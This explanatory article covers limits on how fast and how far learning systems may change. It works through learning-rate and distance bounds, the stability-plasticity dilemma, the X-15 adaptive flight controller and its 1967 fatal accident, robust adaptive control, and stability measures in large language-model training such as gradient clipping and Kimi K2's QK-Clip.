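# Limits on how fast and how far an AI system may change when it learns

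## What it means to limit learning, and what stability and plasticity are

An update limit is a mechanism that bounds how fast or how far a machine-learning system may change as it learns. It is also called a governor or throttle. Engineers build such limits into aircraft controllers that adapt in flight, into robots and game-playing programs, and into the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlimited updates can make training numerically unstable. They can also overwrite skills the system already had, lead it to exploit a mistake in the reward it trains on, or weaken safety behaviour from earlier training.

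The same limits can keep a system from learning what it needs. A controller that adapts too slowly to a damaged wing is of little use to the pilot, and a language model allowed to change very little from its starting point can hardly learn a new skill. Researchers who modelled the brain encountered this conflict decades ago. They call it the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a learning system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it already knows.

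### One weight and its updates

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection carries a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights and any other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a gradient, the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew a little. The basic learning rule moves every parameter against its slope:

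θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss. Each change to θ is called an update, and the learning rate η, also called the step size, scales it.

A model with a single weight w and loss ½hw² shows why the learning rate must be limited. The loss is lowest at w = 0, and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens as w moves away from zero. The gradient is hw, so an update with learning rate η is w ← w − ηhw, or w ← (1 − ηh)w. Each update therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate between 0 and 2/h.

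With h = 10 the threshold is 0.2. Starting from w = 1, three learning rates give three different histories:

| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − ηh | w after 1, 2 and 3 updates | Size of w after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.000001 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.12 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 6.7 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, each update halves the error. At 0.19, each update overshoots zero but ends slightly closer to it than before. At 0.21, each update overshoots zero and ends slightly farther from it, so the error grows without limit.

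With more than one weight, the curvature differs from direction to direction, and the steepest direction determines the maximum learning rate for all of them. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 converges in both directions, while 0.11 diverges along the steep one and so diverges overall. At 0.09, though, the error in the shallow direction shrinks by only 9% per update.

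In a real network the curvature also changes during training. Cohen and colleagues measured the largest curvature, which they call sharpness, and found that training tends to increase it until it reaches 2/η. The simple model predicts that training will diverge at that point, but the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. The loss rose and fell between updates but decreased over longer stretches. So the learning rate sets the speed of training and also keeps it out of regions that curve too sharply for that rate. A small enough rate avoids the threshold, but in one comparison such a rate needed 3,700 updates where a larger one needed 1,000. These runs computed each gradient from the whole training set, which practitioners almost never do. With gradients from random samples, the sharpness did not settle at any fixed value.

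In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) extended the question to large random batches. They trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers (variants of the basic learning rule) at learning rates from one ten-millionth to about one. At the lowest rates, the loss had barely fallen after 200,000 updates. Below the edge, the optimizers gave nearly identical results once they multiplied each learning rate by the optimizer's own gain. For example, momentum, a common addition that carries past gradients forward, multiplies the effective step by ten at its usual decay of 0.9, so a cap on the nominal learning rate may permit far bigger steps than it seems to.

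### What a small step costs

Suppose the best value of w, which has been fixed so far, jumps from 0 to 1. Each update closes a fraction ηh of the remaining gap, so the learner needs about 22 updates to cover 90% of the shift when ηh = 0.1 and four when ηh = 0.5.

Large steps also have a drawback, because a learner can rarely measure its target directly and instead gets readings with random errors. If those errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the weight keeps fluctuating around the target with variance σ²ηh/(2 − ηh). The standard deviation of these fluctuations is 0.23σ at ηh = 0.1 and 0.58σ at ηh = 0.5. At ηh = 1, the weight copies the latest reading, including its error.

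Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a general version of this calculation. His upper bound on the total squared error has a term for the initial error, a term for noise that grows with the step size, and a term for lag behind the target that varies inversely with the square of the step size. The step size that best balances noise against lag grows with the cube root of the target's movement, measured as the sum of its squared jumps, so eight times as much movement calls for a step twice as large. He also shows, for a one-dimensional target with Gaussian noise and over a certain range of movement, that no method can beat a well-chosen constant step by more than a constant factor, even one that can see future readings. In that setting, at least, a cleverer learning rule will not remove the trade-off. Choosing the step well requires knowing the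 noise and the movement, though, and an engineer seldom knows either in advance.

A common method is to shrink the step size over time. The noise then fades, but *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015) points out that the learner also gradually stops adapting. If the one-weight learner uses ηh = 1/i at its i-th update, w is the average of all readings so far. If the level of the readings jumps after 1,000 updates, w then needs another 9,000 updates to move 90% of the way to the new level.

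Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that stores one number with limited precision and tracks a drifting value. They split its prediction error into forgetting, which is useful information that the learner held and lost, and "implasticity", which is useful new information that it failed to take in. Larger step sizes increase forgetting and reduce implasticity over most of the range, with a mild reversal close to a step size of one. The slower the target drifts, the smaller the best step size. Only information that helps with future predictions counts as useful, so losing information that will never matter again does not add to the error. On this view, a limit that preserves everything restricts learning partly to keep information that the learner does not need.

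### What a limit can act on

A per-step limit restrains each update. It may cap the learning rate or the length of the step itself, as gradient clipping does in large training runs. This limits how fast the parameters move but not how far they eventually go, since N steps of size c can add up to a distance of Nc. Ten thousand updates of length 0.001 can move the parameters a distance of 10 if they all point the same way. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is about 0.1. A flaw built into the training signal, such as a reward for the wrong behaviour, is likely to push the parameters in the same direction repeatedly, so small steps only delay its effect.

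A distance limit restrains a model's total change from a reference model, a fixed copy from which the change is measured. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) set a "drift budget" on the straight-line distance between the current parameters and those at the end of the previous task. Their method adds a pull towards the reference to each gradient. The pull strengthens while the distance is more than 5% over the budget, weakens while it is more than 5% under, and otherwise stays the same, so that the controller does not oscillate.

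The budget guarantees that some correct classifications stay correct, for classifiers that score each class by comparing it with the network's internal representation of the input. If no class score can change by more than C times the distance moved, then within a budget of τ the correct class's score can fall by at most Cτ and its closest rival's can rise by at most Cτ. The correct class's lead therefore shrinks by at most 2Cτ, and any classification with a larger lead stays correct. A smaller budget protects more classifications but leaves less room to fit the new task. The method takes a new reference at the start of every task, so the budget applies to each task separately, and the total distance over K tasks can reach Kτ.

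The distance between two sets of parameters is also an imperfect measure of how differently they make a model behave. Take a model with one weight that answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Moving w from 0 to 1 raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving it the same distance from 6 to 7 raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. Something similar holds for whole networks. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that two networks with similar weights compute similar internal features, but its bound on the difference between those features loosens as the weights get larger.

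Many limits therefore measure change in the outputs. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q assign to each. Suppose a reference model answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" otherwise, and after further training the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the new model answered "yes" only 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0.02, and if nothing had changed, it would be zero.

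The order of the two distributions matters. In the first example, the divergence of the new model from the old one is about 0.37, but the divergence of the old from the new is 0.51. Small changes to probabilities near zero can also produce a large divergence. Raising an answer from 0.1% to 10% gives about 0.37, the same as raising it from 50% to 90%. Kumar and colleagues explain D(P‖Q) as the average score a forecaster loses by forecasting Q when the truth is P, if the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

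A system's policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it picks its next action or word. Engineers can use KL divergence to limit how much a single update changes the policy, by comparing the policy before and after the update. They can also use it to limit how far the policy moves in total, by comparing the current policy with the reference model. In practice, they compare policies only in the situations they sample, and behaviour elsewhere may change more.

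Another option is to restrict which parameters may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original network and trains small added layers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares these layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Other methods discourage changes without ruling them out. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) mentions two of these. L2-SP pulls the weights back towards their values before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specific dataset), and elastic weight consolidation resists movement along the directions that matter most for earlier learning. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a separate step size for each weight can determine what the network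 keeps and what it forgets. On simple problems, a 1992 algorithm that tunes those step sizes for their effect on the overall loss kept improving them, whereas the standard optimizers RMSProp and Adam could move them away from better values.

Restricting which parts of a network can change does not limit how much its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues froze an image classifier and trained only 0.44 million added parameters on 100 tasks in a row. Final accuracy fell to 0.66%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes. With the drift budget, the same added parameters reached 73%.

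### Two kinds of stability, two kinds of plasticity

"Stability" can mean numerical stability, where training does not diverge or collapse, or retention, where a system keeps the skills and behaviour it already had. In the one-weight model, keeping the learning rate below 2/h ensures the first but not the second. At a rate of 0.05 the model is numerically stable, yet ten updates after its target moves, only a thousandth of the old error remains, and only a thousandth of any trace of the old value.

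Researchers usually measure retention by testing the model on earlier tasks. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* scores it as one minus the average drop from the model's best past performance on each earlier task. It scores plasticity as the performance reached on a new task divided by the number of passes through the data needed to reach it. Han and colleagues instead measure stability by the distance between old and new weights, which is easier to build into a training procedure. A small distance suggests that the model has retained what it learned, but a large one doesn't show that it has forgotten, since weights that have moved far may still perform the old task well.

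Plasticity, too, can refer to the present or to the long run. A tight limit makes a system slow to learn now, and loosening the limit restores the speed. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things over a long period of training, even if the learning rate stays the same. Han and colleagues describe it as weights that have become a poor starting point for new data. Limiting distance by pulling the weights towards their initial values may slow learning now but preserve the network's ability to learn later, by keeping it close to a good starting point.

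### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Stephen Grossberg, a neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of the brain, named the stability-plasticity dilemma. In *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, he asks how a brain can learn quickly without being forced to forget older, still useful memories just as quickly. His answer is adaptive resonance theory, which dates from 1976. In this theory, feedback from stored categories protects old memories while new learning goes on, and Grossberg says this solves the problem. In *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, he explains that he prefers "dilemma" to the later and now more common term "catastrophic forgetting" because it covers both requirements, fast learning and stable memory, rather than only one way to fail.

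In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first described catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then trained it to add two. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer do the old ones. They tried other learning rates and froze some of the connections, but neither worked satisfactorily. Roger Ratcliff reported the same kind of forgetting in models of recognition memory in 1990. Both studies used tiny networks, but the failed remedies are relevant here because lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to limit updates.

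Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place this failure at one end of a continuum. At the other end is entrenchment, in which a network retains the first things it learns so firmly that it barely learns later ones. They link entrenchment to age-of-acquisition effects in people, who process words learned early in life faster and more accurately than words learned later.

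In the older networks they discuss, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the learning rule multiplies the unit's error by the slope of its response curve. That slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when the output is 0.99, so a unit that has settled near 1 receives almost no correction, even if it is completely wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope prevents this. In the group's simulations, early items had an advantage only when that constant was left out. Entrenched networks also forgot much less when new items arrived, as one would expect if entrenchment and forgetting are opposite ends of the same scale.

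Brains seem to avoid the worst of the dilemma by learning at more than one speed. In an influential 1995 account by McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex absorbs them slowly. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores memories in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory need not overwrite the others.

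Bhasin, Raymond and Goldman (2024), in *Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation*, modeled such an arrangement in another circuit, the one in the cerebellum and brainstem that adjusts reflexive eye movements. In their model, the correct adjustment varies from day to day around an average. With one place to store what it learns, the circuit faces the same tradeoff as the one-weight learner: learning faster corrects more of the day's error but leaves the circuit farther off at the start of the next day. With two places, one site learns and forgets quickly to handle the day's variation, while the other changes slowly and accumulates the average. This reduces both the error that remains after a day's learning and the error at the start of the next day. A slower second site holds a steadier average but takes more sessions to reach it. Storage also limits learning. *Memory consolidation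 from seconds to weeks* argues that a large, slow store only delays catastrophic forgetting, and that a network must be able to forget if it is to go on learning indefinitely.

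## Aircraft controllers that adapt in flight

An aircraft's flight controller compares the motion the pilot commanded with the motion its sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain sets how strongly it reacts to that difference. With a gain of 0.3, a pitch rate that is off by 10 degrees per second produces 3 degrees of tail deflection. An adaptive controller adjusts its gains during the flight. Each gain is a parameter, like a weight in a neural network, and each adjustment is an update, but the new value takes effect immediately, while a person is aboard.

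No single gain is ideal for the whole flight of a very fast aircraft. A small deflection of the control surfaces turns the aircraft sharply at high speed in dense air but does almost nothing near the edge of space. Stability depends on the gain times the effectiveness of the surfaces, much as the convergence of the one-weight model depends on the learning rate times the curvature. If the effectiveness rises and the gain stays high, each correction can overshoot by more than the last, and the oscillation can destroy the aircraft within seconds. If the gain is too low, the aircraft is sluggish and disturbances die out slowly.

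### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which Honeywell had first developed for another spaceplane. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot during the X-15-3's flights.

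The MH-96 set its gain without an air-pressure reading, by raising it until the control loop was about to oscillate, a point engineers call the critical gain. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes how a filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop would go unstable, and a circuit compared their size with a fixed reference. A motor raised the gain when the oscillations were smaller than the reference and lowered it when they were larger. As the control surfaces lost effectiveness in thin air, the gain was supposed to rise in proportion, so that the aircraft always responded the same way.

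This works only if oscillation at that frequency always means the gain is too high, and its absence always means the gain can safely rise. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements also contain that frequency, and they pushed the gain below its critical value. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the minimum gain. The opposite error was more dangerous. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation from the filter. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew into a self-sustaining one, called a limit cycle, in which the control surfaces moved as fast as their actuators could drive them.

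The gain had a minimum, set by fixed-gain channels running alongside the adaptive ones, and a maximum. The engineers lowered both after finding that high gains could make the tail structure resonate. They also made the gain fall faster once the loop began to oscillate. But the maximum was the same in all flight conditions. A gain that suited near-vacuum was far above the critical value in dense air, so the maximum gave no protection during a descent.

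Adaptation helped most when the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere. NASA found that the MH-96 damped out oscillations before the air loads built up, earlier than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s did. In most other phases, pilots rated the two systems about equally. In a simulator, the MH-96 also kept the aircraft manageable after engineers changed its aerodynamics enough to make it unflyable without help. But on two flights the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the gain was too high and the pitch controller was using all the available movement of tail surfaces that also controlled roll.

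### Flight 3-65-97

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a research flight to about 266,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc one minute after launch and put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes.

The noise drove the gains down. This would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, but the MH-96 also used its gain as a sign of how thin the air was. It switched on small steering rockets when the average gain reached 90% and switched them off when the average fell to 60%. With the gains held down, the rockets stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this to Adams. He changed to a separate manual stick, apparently misread his attitude display, and turned the aircraft until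 it was flying sideways. It went into a spin at about 240,000 feet.

According to Thompson and Welsh, Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation during the spin masked the signal that normally reduced the gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin near 120,000 feet and dived into thickening air, where the critical gain was falling fast. The pitch gain should have fallen with it, but an oscillation had already begun in the pitch control loop and prevented the reduction. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, so each sweep took about 0.8 seconds. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and he was killed.

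The official accident board judged that Adams had confused his roll and yaw indications. Thompson and Welsh put only part of the blame on adaptation, since faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this failure. Yet they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. The system had worked as designed, but the design did not account for this combination of events.

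Barshi and colleagues give more weight to the organisation around the pilot. Nobody had required tests of the experiment's electrical equipment under flight conditions, and ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked good while their own data showed malfunctions. They also conclude that the MH-96's limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he took manual control. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) called this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

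### Replaying the accident with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* whether a later design would have saved the aircraft. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation of the aircraft and a reconstructed MH-96. The simulation represents the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and began to spin, and its adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the real flight's excessive wing-rocking or its recovery from the spin.

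The replacement controller has gains that engineers calculated in advance for many flight conditions, plus an adaptive correction. When a control surface reaches the limit of its travel, the aircraft falls short of the command, and no change of gain can fix this. The controller estimates this part of the error and adapts only to the rest. In the simulation, it completed the flight despite the damaged surface.

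The simulation shows that an 80% loss of one tail surface's effect could defeat the reconstructed MH-96, and that the newer design could cope with the same loss. It cannot support the broader conclusion that Dydek (2007) draws from this work in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, that modern controllers would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. A tail surface that loses most of its effect is a different fault from electrical noise that lowers the gains and shuts off the steering rockets. The conference paper's model has no steering rockets and uses an automatic loop in place of the pilot. It limits the tail surfaces' movement to 30 degrees but describes no limit on their speed, although they were moving at their maximum speed during the fatal oscillation.

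### Why a proof of stability was not enough

After the X-15, theorists began to look for adaptive rules that they could prove stable. They usually found a measure of the combined error in the aircraft's motion and the controller's parameters, then showed that the rule could never make it grow. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that such a proof could guarantee little about a real machine. The proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right structure, even if some of its numbers were unknown, but real machines also have fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as structural bending or actuator lag.

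In their best-known example, the designer believes that the system obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u the control. If u = −ky, this system is stable for every positive gain k, and raising k only makes the output settle faster. The real system has an additional lag that dies away in a fraction of a second, and this makes the feedback unstable above a gain of about 17. The desired response requires a gain of 1, so the margin looks ample.

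Noise can gradually raise the gain until the system becomes unstable. Suppose the output should be zero and the adaptive rule raises the gain in proportion to the square of the measured output, dk/dt = m². Without noise, the output dies away and the gain settles. If a disturbance leaves a ripple of amplitude 0.5 in the measurement, m² averages 0.125. Because m² is never negative, the gain cannot come back down. It climbs by an average of 0.125 per second and takes about two minutes to get from 1 to 17. For most of that time the system appears to work well. Rohrs and colleagues' simulations showed this slow drift towards instability, and also a faster failure when the command contained a frequency at which the neglected lag reversed the effect of the control.

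The simplest remedy is to bound the adapted parameters. If k may not exceed 10, the drift stops there, safely below 17. But the designer must know roughly where the danger begins, and a damaged aircraft that needs a gain of 12 will never get it. A bound that is safe in one condition may also be far too high in another, as the X-15's fixed maximum shows.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. In the example, ignoring measurements below 0.6 would remove the drift, since the ripple never exceeds 0.5. But the controller would also ignore a real, lasting error of 0.5. Engineers must set the zone wider than the largest disturbance they expect, so a noisy sensor makes the controller less able to learn.

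Leakage pulls each parameter back towards a default value. With a default of 1 and a leakage rate of 0.05, the rule becomes dk/dt = m² − 0.05(k − 1), and the same ripple now holds the gain at 3.5. But leakage also pulls the gain away from a correct value. If a damaged aircraft needs a gain of 5, the controller can hold it there only while m² averages 0.2, a bigger error than the original ripple. Otherwise the gain decays, the error grows and the controller has to learn again. A later variant scales the leakage with the size of the error, so the pull is weaker when the controller is performing well. Bounds set a hard limit on how far parameters can move and leakage sets a soft one, while a dead zone restricts when updates may happen.

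### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used several of these limits in the controller of a modified F-15 fighter, which had small extra wings, called canards, ahead of the main ones. In the second version of the system, a conventional controller calculated the control movements needed to make the aircraft follow a target response. A small neural network used the remaining error to learn a correction to the commanded roll, pitch and yaw accelerations. Its learning rule included leakage that grew with the error.

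A separate limit acted on the network's output. The correction could vary freely inside a window, and when it reached an edge, the window could move in that direction only at a fixed rate. If the correction stayed at the edge for too long, the system switched the network off. A sudden fault in the network could therefore cause only a small jump in the controls, but a large correction that the aircraft needed would also arrive late.

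In the failure tests, software froze one of the aircraft's stabilators, the movable tail surfaces, while pilots tried to fly in formation. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the network's adaptation generally improved the pitch response but made roll control worse, because pilots' own corrections tended to keep the aircraft oscillating. The flights compared adaptation switched on with adaptation switched off, so they cannot separate the drawbacks of the output limit from the effects of the learning rule.

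### Fast adaptation behind a filter

L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, lets the controller estimate disturbances as quickly as its computer allows. A filter then removes the fast part of the resulting correction before it reaches the control surfaces. In slides on the method, Hovakimyan calls this a separation between adaptation and robustness. Estimation no longer has to be slow to keep the aircraft stable, because the main restriction is now the filter, which determines how abruptly the aircraft's controls respond.

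Critics, among them Petros Ioannou and Romeo Ortega, argued in the 2010s that in its basic form the method gains little or nothing from adapting. A simple case shows why. Let the aircraft's error x obey dx/dt = −ax + u + d, where u is the control and d an unknown disturbance. If estimation is extremely fast, the controller knows d almost exactly, as dx/dt + ax − u. A filter of bandwidth ω then moves the control according to du/dt = −ω(u + d). Substituting the estimate for d makes u cancel on the right-hand side:

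du/dt = −ω(dx/dt + ax)

The faster the L1 controller adapts, the more closely it resembles an ordinary controller that does not adapt and has two fixed gains, ω on the error and ωa on the accumulated error. Engineers have used such controllers for about a century.

The filter also brings back the trade-off between speed and safety. In this example, if the aircraft matches its model, the loop stays stable with a delay of up to π/(2ω) seconds, where ω is the filter's bandwidth. Raising the bandwidth from 10 to 50 radians per second cuts that limit from 0.16 seconds to 0.03. A wider filter therefore lets the aircraft respond sooner to damage but makes a slow actuator or computer more likely to destabilize it.

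Supporters reply that the method lets them calculate bounds on the error before flight, and that it also covers more complicated cases, such as an unknown loss of control effectiveness. They can also cite flight tests, including some on piloted aircraft. Good performance in those tests shows that the whole controller works, but critics would expect the equivalent fixed controller to fly equally well. Answering their objection would require a direct comparison of the two controllers on the same aircraft, with the same filter bandwidth and failures.

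## Large training runs that must not diverge

Training a large language model takes one long sequence of updates, each computed from a batch of text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 67 million, or about 230,000 updates. Each update starts from the result of the one before, as in an adaptive flight controller, so one error can spoil everything that follows, and few laboratories could afford to repeat such a run.

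The usual sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Some spikes subside, while others leave the model worse than before or end in divergence. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of spikes in language-model training, detects them by comparing each loss with the median of recent losses. This test can miss a loss that rises and stays high, because the median rises too, so the study also reports the highest and final losses.

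In the one-weight model, a single bad batch can do lasting damage. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a curvature of 10, each update multiplies the error by −0.5, and training converges. Suppose a batch of corrupted text moves the weight into a region where the curvature is 20. The factor there is −2, so the error doubles in size with every update, even if all later batches are clean. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible triggers, including rounding errors that are biased in one direction and so accumulate in the weights.

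### Warm-up, decay and clipping

Engineers usually begin a run with warm-up, raising the learning rate from near zero over the first updates. At that point the weights are random, the gradients are erratic, and the optimizer has too few past gradients to scale its steps well. Towards the end, engineers lower the rate, which reduces the noise that random batches add to the weights.

According to Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the learning rate warmed up over the first 500 updates, or 0.2% of the run. It then stayed at 0.0002 for 10 trillion tokens and fell to 0.00002 over the other 5.5 trillion. It averaged about 0.00011 during the decline, so the later text had roughly half as much influence per update as the earlier text. Anyone who wants to teach the finished model much more has to raise the rate again, at the risk of making it forget what it learned.

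Raising the learning rate mid-run can itself cause the loss to spike. In the small language model experiments of *Musec* (2026), the training script raised the learning rate by 52% near update 400, while also doubling the batch size and widening the span of text the model could draw on. The loss spiked under every optimizer tested, but because these changes were simultaneous, the spikes can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

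Gradient clipping responds to individual batches. It leaves a gradient g alone unless its length, or norm, exceeds a cap c, and then shrinks it to that length:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

A gradient of (30, 40) has a norm of 50. Clipping the norm to 1 turns it into (0.6, 0.8), which is fifty times shorter but points the same way. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent then moves the weights by 0.1 instead of 5. Capping each number separately would give (1, 1) and change the direction. Because clipping depends only on the gradient's norm, it weakens the influence of both corrupted text and valuable text that the model predicts poorly.

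### How Adam rescales steps

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adds a pull of the weights towards zero. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. Leaving out a correction for the first updates and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule with its default settings is:

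m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − ηm/√v

If every gradient were fifty times smaller, m and √v would both be fifty times smaller, and the step would not change. A parameter with small, steady gradients therefore moves as fast as one with large, steady gradients. This is convenient in a network whose layers have gradients of very different sizes. (It works badly for systems that learn from one observation at a time, as the next section explains.)

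Clipping the gradient does not cap the final step in Adam, because Adam divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, v. Suppose a weight has had a gradient of 0.01 for a long time, so that each step equals the learning rate η. A bad batch then produces a gradient of 50. Without clipping, m jumps to about 5 and √v to about 1.58, so the step is 3.2η. If clipping first cuts the gradient to 1, m is 0.109 and √v is 0.033, so the step is slightly larger, at 3.3η.

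Clipping still helps in later updates. Without it, the large gradient raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, so much that the weight's ordinary steps stay below half their normal size for about 9,000 updates, compared with about 1,200 with clipping. An engineer who wants to cap the step itself must apply the cap after Adam divides by the square root of v.

### The cap on attention in Kimi K2

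Moonshot used a newer optimizer, Muon, because in its earlier experiments models trained with Muon learned more than models trained with AdamW from the same amount of text and computing. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and rescales each update so that it is equally strong in every direction it affects. The size of the update then depends on the learning rate and the matrix's dimensions, and very little on the norm of the gradient. The weights can still grow large over thousands of updates, because Muon fixes only the size of each update.

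The growth caused problems in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on the others. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head uses one weight matrix to compute a "query" for a token and another to compute a "key" for each token it might draw on. The head multiplies query and key to get a score called a logit, then gives each token a share of attention proportional to e raised to its logit. A token whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the share. When logits are near 1,000, a 1% change in one of them can change the ratio between two shares by a factor of about 22,000. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token also receives almost no correction through those shares, much like the entrenched units in older networks.

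When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon, its largest attention logits passed 1,000 within 15,000 updates. The team had seen such growth less often with AdamW. It suspects that Muon's even updates are more likely to strengthen directions already strong in the weights, and that multiplying queries by keys then compounds the growth.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts after each update. If the largest logit S that a head produced on the current batch exceeds a cap τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √(τ/S). Kimi K2's cap was 100, so if a head's largest logit was 400, QK-Clip would halve both matrices, which brings the logit back to 100. Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by τ/S. The cap is approximate because S comes from the weights before the update and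 the next batch may produce a larger logit.

Like the fixed bound on an aircraft's adapted gain, QK-Clip limits one quantity known to become dangerous and lets the rest of the model move any distance from its starting point. In Kimi K2, 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904, exceeded the cap at least once in the first 70,000 updates. After that, every head stayed below the cap of 100, so QK-Clip had no further effect.

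The published loss curve, which Moonshot plotted without smoothing, has no spikes, although it omits the very beginning of training. This shows that a model with a trillion parameters can train smoothly with QK-Clip. It is weaker evidence that QK-Clip was the reason, because Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without it. To check whether QK-Clip harms learning, the team trained two models of 3 billion parameters, one with plain Muon and one with a much tighter cap of 30. The loss curves were nearly identical, and the team found no statistically significant drop on later tests. If this holds at full size, the limit made learning faster overall, because it let Moonshot use the more efficient optimizer with almost no harm to the model.

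### Later use of the cap

Other developers have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large language model, describes the same growth of logits under Muon. Its developers applied QK-Clip every tenth update, with a cap of 100 for most of training and 200 for a stage with very long texts. *DriveZero* (2026) used a cap of 1,000 in a vision model for self-driving cars. Training with the cap was smoother and ended at a lower loss than training without it, which had loss spikes.

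Another option is to normalise the queries and keys, which fixes their scale before the head multiplies them. Moonshot could not do this because Kimi K2's attention design never computes the full keys when the model is in use. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that under Muon, logits kept growing when the model normalised all the heads of a layer together, because a few heads could become very large while the total stayed fixed. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth in a side experiment, but the developers did not use this version for their main results.

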